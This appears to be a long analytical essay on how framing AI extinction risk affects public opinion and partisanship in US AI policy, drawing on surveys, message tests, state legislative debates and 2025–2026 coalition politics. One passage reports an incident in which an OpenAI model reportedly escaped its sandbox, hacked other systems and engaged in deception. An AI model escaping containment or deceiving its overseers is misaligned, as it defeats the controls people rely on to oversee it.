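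Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one clearly differs from zero. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in May, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this fall. Its uncorrected P-value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so the headlines probably did not cause a fall as large as May's in that sample. But the experiments differed, as half of the May participants were British and each person in May rated one immediate harm, whereas people in June rated all of them.

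Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present ones. This qualified claim fits the numbers better than the flat denial in the paper's title. Some defenders prefer the denial. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true".

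The ratings also don't measure the competition between risks that worries critics. A participant can rate both extinction and job loss nine out of ten, but a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. Participants also answered after reading a few headlines, while critics are concerned about the effects of years of news coverage.

Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which would be surprising if they had taken in the idea of everybody dying. Perhaps the headlines didn't distract people because few came to take extinction as seriously as existential-risk researchers do. If so, a more persuasive message might distract more. Still, these experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias and jobs.

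### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Many critics are more worried about laws, money and research than about survey answers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct their argument from the popular media:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets AI companies turn public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to focus their legislative proposals on future AI.
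2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for premise 1. They think ChatGPT explains both the alarm about AI risk and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, the same year he vetoed SB 1047.

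They also doubt premise 2, because attention to extinction can bring attention to other risks. But they concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about current harms might want developers to remove biased and toxic material from their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would do nothing to prevent extinction.

The California example is the most persuasive, because one governor considered both kinds of bill in the same year. But it can't show what else the legislature might have passed if it had not spent time on SB 1047. The reconstruction also leaves out the simplest way distraction could happen. A foundation officer who comes to believe that extinction matters most may move money from AI ethics to AI safety, without any hype, lobbying or legislation. Rejecting premise 1 does not rule this out. Co-author Risto Uuk also works for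 the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter provoked much of the criticism.

Much of the evidence that Swoboda and colleagues cite comes from a 2023 analysis by an effective altruist who worked in AI governance. The analyst checked whether current harms had lost attention after extinction risk became prominent that spring. In Google search data, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in copyright and a rise of the same size in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

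The Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years that August, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. By contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit covered subjects related to extinction.

The analyst called each of these pieces of evidence weak and admitted that the causal model behind the search results was inaccurate. The evidence also covers only a few months, and foundations can take longer than that to change their priorities. The money available for AI safety has grown enormously since then.

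Testing whether extinction risk distracts funders today would require tracing what foundations cut when they began to spend more on it. The money may have come from AI ethics, but also from malaria nets or a billionaire's savings. Testing for distraction in research agendas would require finding out what new safety researchers would otherwise have studied.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Talk of extinction may not move people to act, even if it does not distract them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would do most to get them to act, for example by adding their name to a petition or writing to a politician who represents them. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each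 of 15 questions, respondents saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, each respondent saw each message about three times.

Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also scored well, and their scores varied the least. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

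This method, called maximum difference scaling, measures only relative appeal. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people choose it as the most compelling minus the number of times they choose it as the least compelling. Each question adds one point to one message and takes one from another, so the 18 scores add up to zero. Some messages must therefore score zero or below, even if all of them would move people to act. The test also had no control group, so it can't show that extinction messages put people off.

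Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can also lower a theme's average considerably. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero.

The result gives campaigners a good reason not to rely on extinction alone. But it doesn't support a technical frame, because none of the six themes presented AI safety as a technical problem. Nor does it help critics who want to talk about power, because inequality, the theme closest to theirs, also tended to do badly, though it appealed more to people aged 25 to 34. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so a catastrophic risk can interest conservatives when it sounds like a matter of national security.

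Trippenbach and colleagues had a stake in the result. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which had already researched which parts of the public would be easiest to mobilize on AI. They use the test to recommend that campaigners first win attention with everyday harms and then connect those harms to broader rules, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and liability.

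They also had a theory that predicted the result. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

The strategy works only if concern about jobs or children leads to rules that also reduce extinction risk. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could instead get no further than age limits for chatbots. Critics also suspect that technical language hides something, and a campaigner who talks about jobs mainly to prevent extinction invites the same suspicion.

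An experiment with a control group produced results more favorable to extinction messages. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Roniger describes research for a master's dissertation at Oxford in which 1,200 Americans received fearful, hopeful or mixed appeals about existential risk from AI. All three appeals increased support for regulating AI. The fearful appeal raised people's sense of the risk most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in development. The hopeful appeal increased support for regulation most, partly by convincing people that regulation could work. These results are compatible with the message test, because the least compelling of its six themes could still be more persuasive than no message.

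The danger may also have become easier to believe in since Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test in October 2025. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August, in which conservatives and liberals used dials to record their reactions to a script. In July, the script cited warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

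In August, the script instead described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox (a closed test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script persuaded men and women of both ideologies. But other parts of the script had also changed. For example, the claim that AI is dehumanizing replaced the claim that it makes people dumber. The incident may therefore not explain all of the persuasion, and focus groups are a poor way to measure the size of an effect.

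In July, participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were also more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation." This is probably the best support in these studies for a technical message, since a test or a kill switch sounds more technical than regulation in general. But the script that persuaded both sides also covered jobs, privacy, harm to children, and people using AI to gain control over others, so participants evidently did not need a purely technical case.

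Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, offer further evidence that people respond to catastrophes when they are described concretely. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. In their national sample, 70 percent of voters wanted to penalize a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Similar shares wanted penalties if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant (69 percent) or gave instructions to a terrorist (70 percent).

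### Political frames and party endorsements

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators, sending each one of six messages at random (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of faulty facial recognition. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet. A control message gave only basic information about the think tank.

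Schiff and Schiff sent legislators messages about AI and measured engagement by whether they clicked on the material, clicked on a link to register for a webinar, or attended the webinar. Stories increased engagement by 30 percent over the control message, and expert information did no better than stories. Among legislators of both parties, messages about social and ethical effects worked as well as those about economics and geopolitics.

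These results count against the idea that legislators will listen only to technical expertise, or that Republicans will ignore an ethical message. But a legislator who clicks commits to very little. A story that interests both parties may still divide them once it is attached to a bill, as arguments about equity did in the state debates that Jacobson and colleagues studied.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested policy proposals rather than messages. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for governing AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal favored either safety or innovation, gave authority to either government or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. By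 varying these features independently, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favored safety than one that favored innovation, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. Left-right ideology made no difference to whether people supported regulating AI or to which features they preferred. Americans favored government authority over self-regulation by companies, so a proposal about who should have power over AI will not necessarily put the public off.

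This is encouraging for anyone who wants bipartisan safety rules, because it suggests that the rules do not by themselves divide left from right. But Lundgren and Tallberg pooled all seven countries to compare ideologies, and Americans were only about a seventh of the sample, so the comparison could miss a split in the United States. They also did not tell respondents which party or politician supported a proposal, which voters would soon learn in a real campaign.

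Toscano and Stone did use party labels. They asked each respondent to imagine that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district had taken one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants to supply data centers. They asked whether the position would make the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

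Both Trump and Harris voters favored candidates who supported liability. Republican voters turned against Republican candidates who supported limits on state regulation in the states Trump won most heavily, but favored such candidates in the most Democratic states. The Institute for Family Studies had publicly opposed these limits. Toscano and Stone warn that what people say about changing their votes deserves some skepticism.

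Toscano and Stone's experiment shows how a position on AI affects a candidate. It did not measure how a candidate's support for a policy affects opinion of that policy, which is what people who worry about polarization want to know.

Their survey also included quotations from public figures, without the speakers' names. Forty-four percent of voters agreed with a statement by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI was working against ordinary workers and installing a rich and powerful elite. Only a statement by Pope Leo XIV about moral discernment won more agreement. Thirty-two percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. So a message about elite power can do well with voters, and this one came from the right. But none of the quotations described a technical safety problem, and respondents might have reacted differently if they had known Hawley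 was the speaker.

No published experiment appears to vary which party supports an AI safety rule and then measure support for the rule, or to compare a message about corporate power directly with one about technical failure. Research on older issues suggests that party support matters a great deal. In experiments on welfare policy published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen told participants which party supported a proposal. Their opinions depended almost entirely on their own party's position rather than the proposal's content, though they denied that their party had influenced them.

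Party support might matter less for AI than for welfare, which had divided Americans for decades, or it might matter more because most voters know little about AI policy. If Cohen's findings apply to AI, defenders of nonpartisanship are right to worry about one party adopting AI safety as its own cause, and Lovely is too confident that a popular cause can survive it. But careful technical wording would then offer little protection, because voters would pay more attention to who supported a rule than to how its supporters described it.

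## Surveys on whether AI safety has become partisan

Defenders who advise campaigners to stay neutral assume that AI is not yet a partisan issue. Polls can test this assumption, but opinions about AI companies, regulation, and extinction risk are separate, and the parties may disagree on one and agree on the others. For example, someone can admire OpenAI, want the government to regulate it, and fear that AI will cause human extinction.

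The size of a gap between the parties also matters less than whether majorities of both parties are on the same side. If 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans want more regulation, politicians in both parties can support it without defying most of their own voters. With the same gap at 70 and 48 percent, Republican politicians would have a reason to vote no.

### AI companies

Americans' opinions of AI companies have begun to divide by party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares a survey from February 17–23, 2026 with one from 2024. In 2024, 59 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 65 percent for Democrats and 53 percent for Republicans.

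The Axios Harris Poll, which scores the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America, showed a similar change. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th, but Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Without that quarrel, Anthropic's reputation might also have improved among Republicans relative to Democrats.

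These results give defenders some reason to fear that attacks on corporate power will appeal more to one party than they once did. But most Republicans still have little confidence in the companies, so these attacks could still persuade them. Cooperating with the companies is not politically neutral either, because a safety organization known for its work with OpenAI may now put off some Democrats, even if it uses technical language.

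### Regulation

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of a national survey, with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Most respondents took part in both. The survey asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and whether people would support or oppose new data centers in their area. The table shows the answers alongside Pew's, in percent.

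| Opinion | Survey | Democrats, earlier | Republicans, earlier | Democrats, later | Republicans, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, 2024 and February 2026 | 59 | 60 | 65 | 53 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, 2024 and February 2026 | 54 | 70 | 74 | 61 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early and mid-2026 | 77 | 53 | 80 | 58 |
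| Oppose new data centers in their area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, early and mid-2026 | 57 | 39 | 69 | 54 |

Republicans had less confidence in the government than Democrats did when Joe Biden was president, but more after Donald Trump replaced him. People probably based their answers partly on who was in office. A Democrat can want strict rules and still doubt that the Trump administration would enforce them well. Supporters of a new AI regulator should therefore expect trust in it to change depending on who is president, even if engineers run it.

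The change in opinion on data centers is more surprising, because Republican opposition rose by 15 points in about four months under a Republican president who was promoting AI. Voters evidently do not always follow their party's leader, though Geoffrey Cohen's welfare experiments might suggest they would. But people can see a data center and worry about its effect on their electricity bills. They may rely more on their party when they judge a law that requires safety tests on unreleased models, because they can't see those tests.

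In other polls, too, Republican voters are less hostile to regulation than their leaders. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports on a May poll in which only 13 percent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies. Toscano and Stone found in their January report that 62 percent of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes, and that about 80 percent wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Trump and Harris voters both strongly supported such policies.

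Support has not faded since. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a mid-September 2026 survey of 1,074 likely voters. Asked to choose, 64 percent said the government needs to regulate AI, up from 61 percent in March, and 26 percent said it should stay out of the way and let the free market decide.

Most of these questions don't mention any drawbacks of regulation, and "regulation" can mean anything from a warning label to a ban. The results show that Republican voters don't reject regulation on principle, but not how many would support a particular law after hearing their own party's case against it.

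### Extinction and competition with China

Pollsters have asked much less about extinction, and seldom in a way that shows how the parties differ. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll from September in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A majority that large must include many people from both parties, but the parties could still differ considerably.

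The nearest substitute is a question about human control in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults from September 24–28. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. The parties differed more on the pace of development, which 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans considered too fast. Respondents who want human control may be worried about machines denying insurance claims rather than about extinction. Still, this is the best evidence that the concern closest to AI safety has not become partisan.

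Republicans and Democrats disagree more about what to give up for safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that, in the same poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high priority to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm. In the Politico poll that Goddard describes, Trump voters were especially concerned with keeping America's lead.

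Three polls suggest that support for caution depends on how clearly the question states its cost:

- In December 2025, a Fox News poll that Balara (2025) reported asked registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Democrats favored caution more than Republicans did, but majorities of both chose it.
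- In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority did. Republicans were clearly less favorable, though more of them supported stricter rules than opposed them.
- In September 2026, the Politico poll asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind in order to reduce the risk. Respondents were split.

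Different firms asked these questions at different times, so the decline could have other causes. Even Change Research's results are hard to compare over time. Swartz says majorities in every party preferred stricter rules in March 2025, but that question mentioned American companies becoming less competitive, not the loss of a national lead.

The China argument is a problem for the view that political framings split coalitions, because this divisive framing comes mostly from people who oppose regulation. Swartz says that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have used it. Even if campaigners describe a limit on training in purely technical terms, opponents can reply that China will not observe it. Campaigners need an answer to that reply, and any answer will involve foreign policy.

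### Which party voters trust

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. When the Associated Press and NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in July that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. The Washington Times (2026) described similar distrust in an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March.

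Rasmussen Reports found a significant Democratic advantage on AI a week before the AP-NORC poll found almost none. Rasmussen surveyed likely voters, while AP-NORC surveyed all adults. The polls may also have offered different answer choices, and a poll will show less partisanship if respondents can say they trust neither party than if they must choose one.

The partisan gap is much larger when survey questions name politicians. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight areas. On regulating AI, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said that Harris would have done better, a gap of 65 points. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) notes that this was the smallest of the eight gaps and compares it with gaps of 75 and 76 points on immigration, inflation and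 the economy. But the detailed results also show a gap of 66 points on lowering prescription drug costs, so by this measure AI regulation is about as partisan as drug prices.

Most people answer the question by deciding whether they prefer Harris or Trump, so it measures opinions of the candidates more than opinions about AI. This should worry defenders of nonpartisanship, because a voter who distrusts both parties on AI in the abstract may quickly take a side when choosing between two familiar politicians.

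Many opinions on AI are also unsettled. The Annenberg Public Policy Center compared the answers of the 1,241 people who took part in both rounds. The correlation between a person's earlier and later answers was 0.64 on AI's effect on the country and 0.55 on local data centers, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some of the change is probably noise, such as people hesitating between "somewhat" and "very". But politicians and campaigners still have plenty of room to influence views this unsettled.

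### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Officials have more influence than polls of voters suggest, because they write the laws and voters learn their party's position from them. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and another 504 in spring 2023, after its release.

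In 2022, 75 percent of Democratic officials and 43 percent of Republican officials agreed that the government should regulate AI. A year later, the figures were 84 and 68 percent, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. The share of officials who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative overall also rose, from 35 to 55 percent.

The two surveys sampled different officials, and Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out causes other than ChatGPT. Still, the results suggest that events can bring the parties closer even if campaigners do not change how they describe the problem. Hatz and colleagues expect support for regulation may jump again when AI next advances suddenly.

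Even in 2023, the parties agreed more about AI's effects than about what to do. Democratic officials supported a wide range of policies more than Republican officials did, including regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Three years later, the public shows much the same pattern, with broad agreement on human control and less on slowing AI down.

### State legislators

Jacobson and colleagues examined where such agreement fails. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all state legislators. The offices that answered were probably more interested in AI than most. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, the survey could also have missed moderate differences between the parties.

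The parties mostly agreed on general statements. Sixty-five percent of legislators thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference by party. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, rather than something that would be easy to address.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed over how to regulate AI. Respondents could choose formal regulation, government monitoring and incentives without formal regulation, or self-regulation by companies. Formal regulation was chosen by 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans, and most Republicans preferred monitoring and incentives. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support legislation to increase the government's capacity and expertise in AI. This proposal divided the parties more than talk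 of ethical risks did, even though hiring experts sounds like a technical measure.

The gap between the parties also depended on how AI was used. Fifty-one percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 percent. The parties hardly differed on self-driving cars. The wording may explain some of this variation. The policing question mentioned civil rights groups and arrests in minority neighborhoods, while the question about cars mentioned malfunctions and hacking. If the wording did matter, the survey is evidence that an association with an old dispute can divide people over a new technology.

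Jacobson and colleagues then studied debates in three states, drawing on hearings, speeches and votes. They treated the two Illinois bills in the table as one case.

| Debate | What the bill required | Who took part | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019, pretrial release | Public access to information about risk-assessment algorithms | Bail industry in favor; defense attorneys' association against | Unanimous |
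| Illinois, 2019, hiring | Notice and consent before AI reviews a video interview | Little outside opposition | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021, hiring | Reports on applicants' race from companies that let AI alone choose whom to interview | Some concern about the burden on small businesses | Small bloc of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021, insurance | Testing for discrimination by insurers, who report the results | Civil rights and consumer groups in favor; insurers and chambers of commerce against | Party line |
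| Colorado, 2022, facial recognition | Pause on new purchases by police and public schools, with interim rules | Six academics in favor; a security trade association and the company Clearview AI against | Republicans divided |

All four of the study's triggers of party conflict appear in these debates. Illinois legislators changed the definition of the problem from privacy to racial bias, and the policy tool from notifying applicants to reporting on them. The stakeholders in Colorado's insurance debate, business and civil rights groups, were familiar opponents. The fourth trigger is the policy area, and the facial-recognition debate shows how legislators can use subsystem shopping to avoid an area likely to trigger party conflict.

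A bill about police use of facial recognition would normally be treated as a criminal justice bill, and the parties already had fixed positions on criminal justice. Colorado's bill also covered schools, which made it an education bill too. Jacobson and colleagues think this helped legislators avoid the usual dispute over crime. Some who had loudly opposed the insurance bill a year earlier voted for this one.

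The bill had advantages besides a better choice of policy area. It mainly restrained public agencies, whereas the insurance bill imposed duties on private businesses. All the academics who testified supported it, and legislators of both parties had said in the survey that they would listen to academics on specific issues. Even the state's association of police chiefs favored a pause until rules were in place. Clearview AI, founded in 2017, had little lobbying experience. AI companies now employ far more lobbyists, so a similar bill would probably meet better-organized opposition today.

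Idaho's unanimous vote is also weaker evidence for careful wording than it first appears, because the bill itself changed before that vote. The original bill would have required proof that the algorithms were free of bias. When opponents at a committee hearing disputed the danger of bias, the sponsor argued for transparency instead, but the committee still passed the bill only narrowly. He then offered to amend it, and legislators removed the proof requirement.

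### Binding rules

The surveys support the defenders' assumption that AI safety is not yet fully partisan. Most voters trust neither party much on AI, and similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want humans to stay in control of it. A campaigner who ties that concern to one party or to an unrelated dispute could lose the support of people who would otherwise agree.

Defenders go too far if they infer that careful framing will keep binding rules out of party politics. Campaigners can choose how to define a problem, and they have some influence over who testifies and which committee hears the bill. But a law that lets a regulator stop a company from training a model is formal regulation whatever they call it, and many Republican legislators objected to formal regulation before there was much of an AI lobby to encourage them. This helps explain Jacobson and colleagues' finding that early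 agreement narrowed as bills became stricter.

How binding a rule is does not fully explain whether support for it splits by party. Colorado's insurance law had no enforcement provisions but passed on a party-line vote, while the pause on facial recognition won some Republican support. Whom a law restrains also seems to matter. This offers AI safety campaigners little reassurance, because most of the rules they want would restrain private companies.

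Technical vocabulary may no longer be neutral either. People in the field had used the word "safety" to avoid sounding political. But Jacobson and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that Vice President JD Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Campaigners do not need equal enthusiasm from both parties. Thirty-eight percent of the Republican legislators in the survey favored formal regulation, and 58 percent of Republican voters now say the government has done too little. If Democrats are mostly united, a law needs only a minority of Republican votes, even in the US Senate. Campaigners could therefore accept some party conflict and concentrate on keeping those Republican votes, instead of weakening a bill until nobody objects.

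## Left-right coalitions on AI in the United States, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, opponents of the AI industry won far more Republican votes than they needed to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the opposition only picked up after the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for it without knowing that it contained the moratorium. Senators cannot filibuster this kind of budget bill, so the 53 Republican senators could have passed the moratorium without any Democrats. Its opponents needed at least four of those Republicans to remove it.

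Republican opponents of the moratorium mostly talked about children and the powers of the states. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator who otherwise wanted light regulation to encourage innovation, objected that it would undo child-protection legislation Texas had just passed. Greene said it violated states' rights. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors wrote that they supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but not a provision that took away their power to protect their citizens. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, sounded more like the left when he said that "these tech bros" could not go unregulated for a decade.

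The opponents on the left included union leaders and Senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes Democratic Senator Chris Murphy, who explained the fight by saying that the rich and powerful, particularly the AI industry, control the Trump White House. The 17 governors were unlikely to endorse that explanation, since their letter praised Trump's plans for AI.

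Three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, opposed the moratorium. If every Democrat also voted to remove it, they would need one more Republican vote. Ted Cruz, who strongly backed the moratorium, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some state laws. The compromise collapsed after Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's office. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then introduced an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate passed it 99 to 1.

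That margin exaggerates the size of the coalition. Mark Beall of the bipartisan AI Policy Network told Woolf that by about one in the morning everyone had realized the moratorium lacked the votes. After that, senators who would have accepted it had little reason to vote for a losing provision, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

The allies opposed the same moratorium with little common framing of the issue. If Congress leaves the states free to regulate AI, Texas can keep its light rules and California can write strict ones, so Paxton and Bernie Sanders did not have to agree on what a good AI law would contain. They would have had to agree on that to support a federal safety law. The moratorium fight is therefore good evidence that left and right can block a bill together without a common framing, but much weaker evidence that they could pass a bill that way.

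Critics of the industry also disagree about the danger. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to create something greater than the human mind was among the most blasphemous things anyone could do. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 urged caution but wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly." The investor Roger McNamee, who blames the companies' power on decades of favoring capital, thinks AI could threaten humanity's existence only by putting everyone out of work and provoking a revolution. Allen might support a ban on superintelligence, but the ministers probably would not, and McNamee would see little point in one.

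### The executive order and a federal bargain

Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, tried again in November 2025, and Weigel found Republicans openly split. Congress left preemption out of that year's defense bill, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. In it, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had pointed out a few days earlier that an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

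The order also called for a federal law that would preempt many state AI laws but exempt state rules on child safety and data center construction. Such a law would address Paxton's main objection to the moratorium and might win over other Republicans who had opposed it for similar reasons. People who worry about frontier models would then have fewer allies.

That would be a literal split, because allies would leave. A coalition can also lose votes on a bill while its members stay on good terms, or one party's leaders can turn against the whole cause. Anyone who blames a political frame for such a loss has to show at least that the loss came after campaigners adopted the frame.

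In this case Republican leaders were hostile first. Trump was trying to override state laws in 2025, while Guardrails Alliance, one of the main populist groups on the left, did not launch until June 2026. Opponents had also presented AI safety as the project of one faction. In November 2025 Josh Vlasto, spokesman for the industry-funded group Leading the Future, told Weigel that Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York, was a front for the effective altruism movement. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires new AI safety standards. Bores also used charged language, accusing the industry of seeking "unbridled control over the American worker."

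Opposition to preemption later made it harder to accept a possible bargain that Leicht describes, a federal draft that combined safety rules with preemption of many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft forcefully. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to the Public First super PACs, ran ads against Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The ads linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, but did not mention the merits of the draft's safety rules.

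Leicht grants that there were reasons to refuse the deal, such as the strength of existing state laws and the chance of better terms, but thinks it would have brought real safety gains. If so, keeping the coalition together may have meant giving up those gains, a drawback that defenders of nonpartisanship seldom mention. When opposition to preemption is what unites left and right, a safety group that drops it in a deal risks losing allies on both sides.

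### Three strategies for the midterms

In the 2026 midterms, groups on each side of the AI debate spent money through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two largest networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, though whether it is independent of the company is a separate question. Both networks tried to be bipartisan, with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

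Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together campaigned against AI-industry money. Guardrails Alliance began as a $5 million super PAC backed by tech workers and unions (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. In October, Guardrails Action warned politicians to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

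*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide that the Higher Ground Institute updated three days after the election, lists many of the results. The table shows the main general-election races the guide names and two candidates who had Leading the Future's support, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). The table leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

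| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, candidates it backed | Won: Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | Won: Ricketts. Lost: De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |
| Leading the Future, candidates it backed | Won: Moskowitz. Lost: Gomez | Lost: Graham, Flint, Buckhout, Feely |
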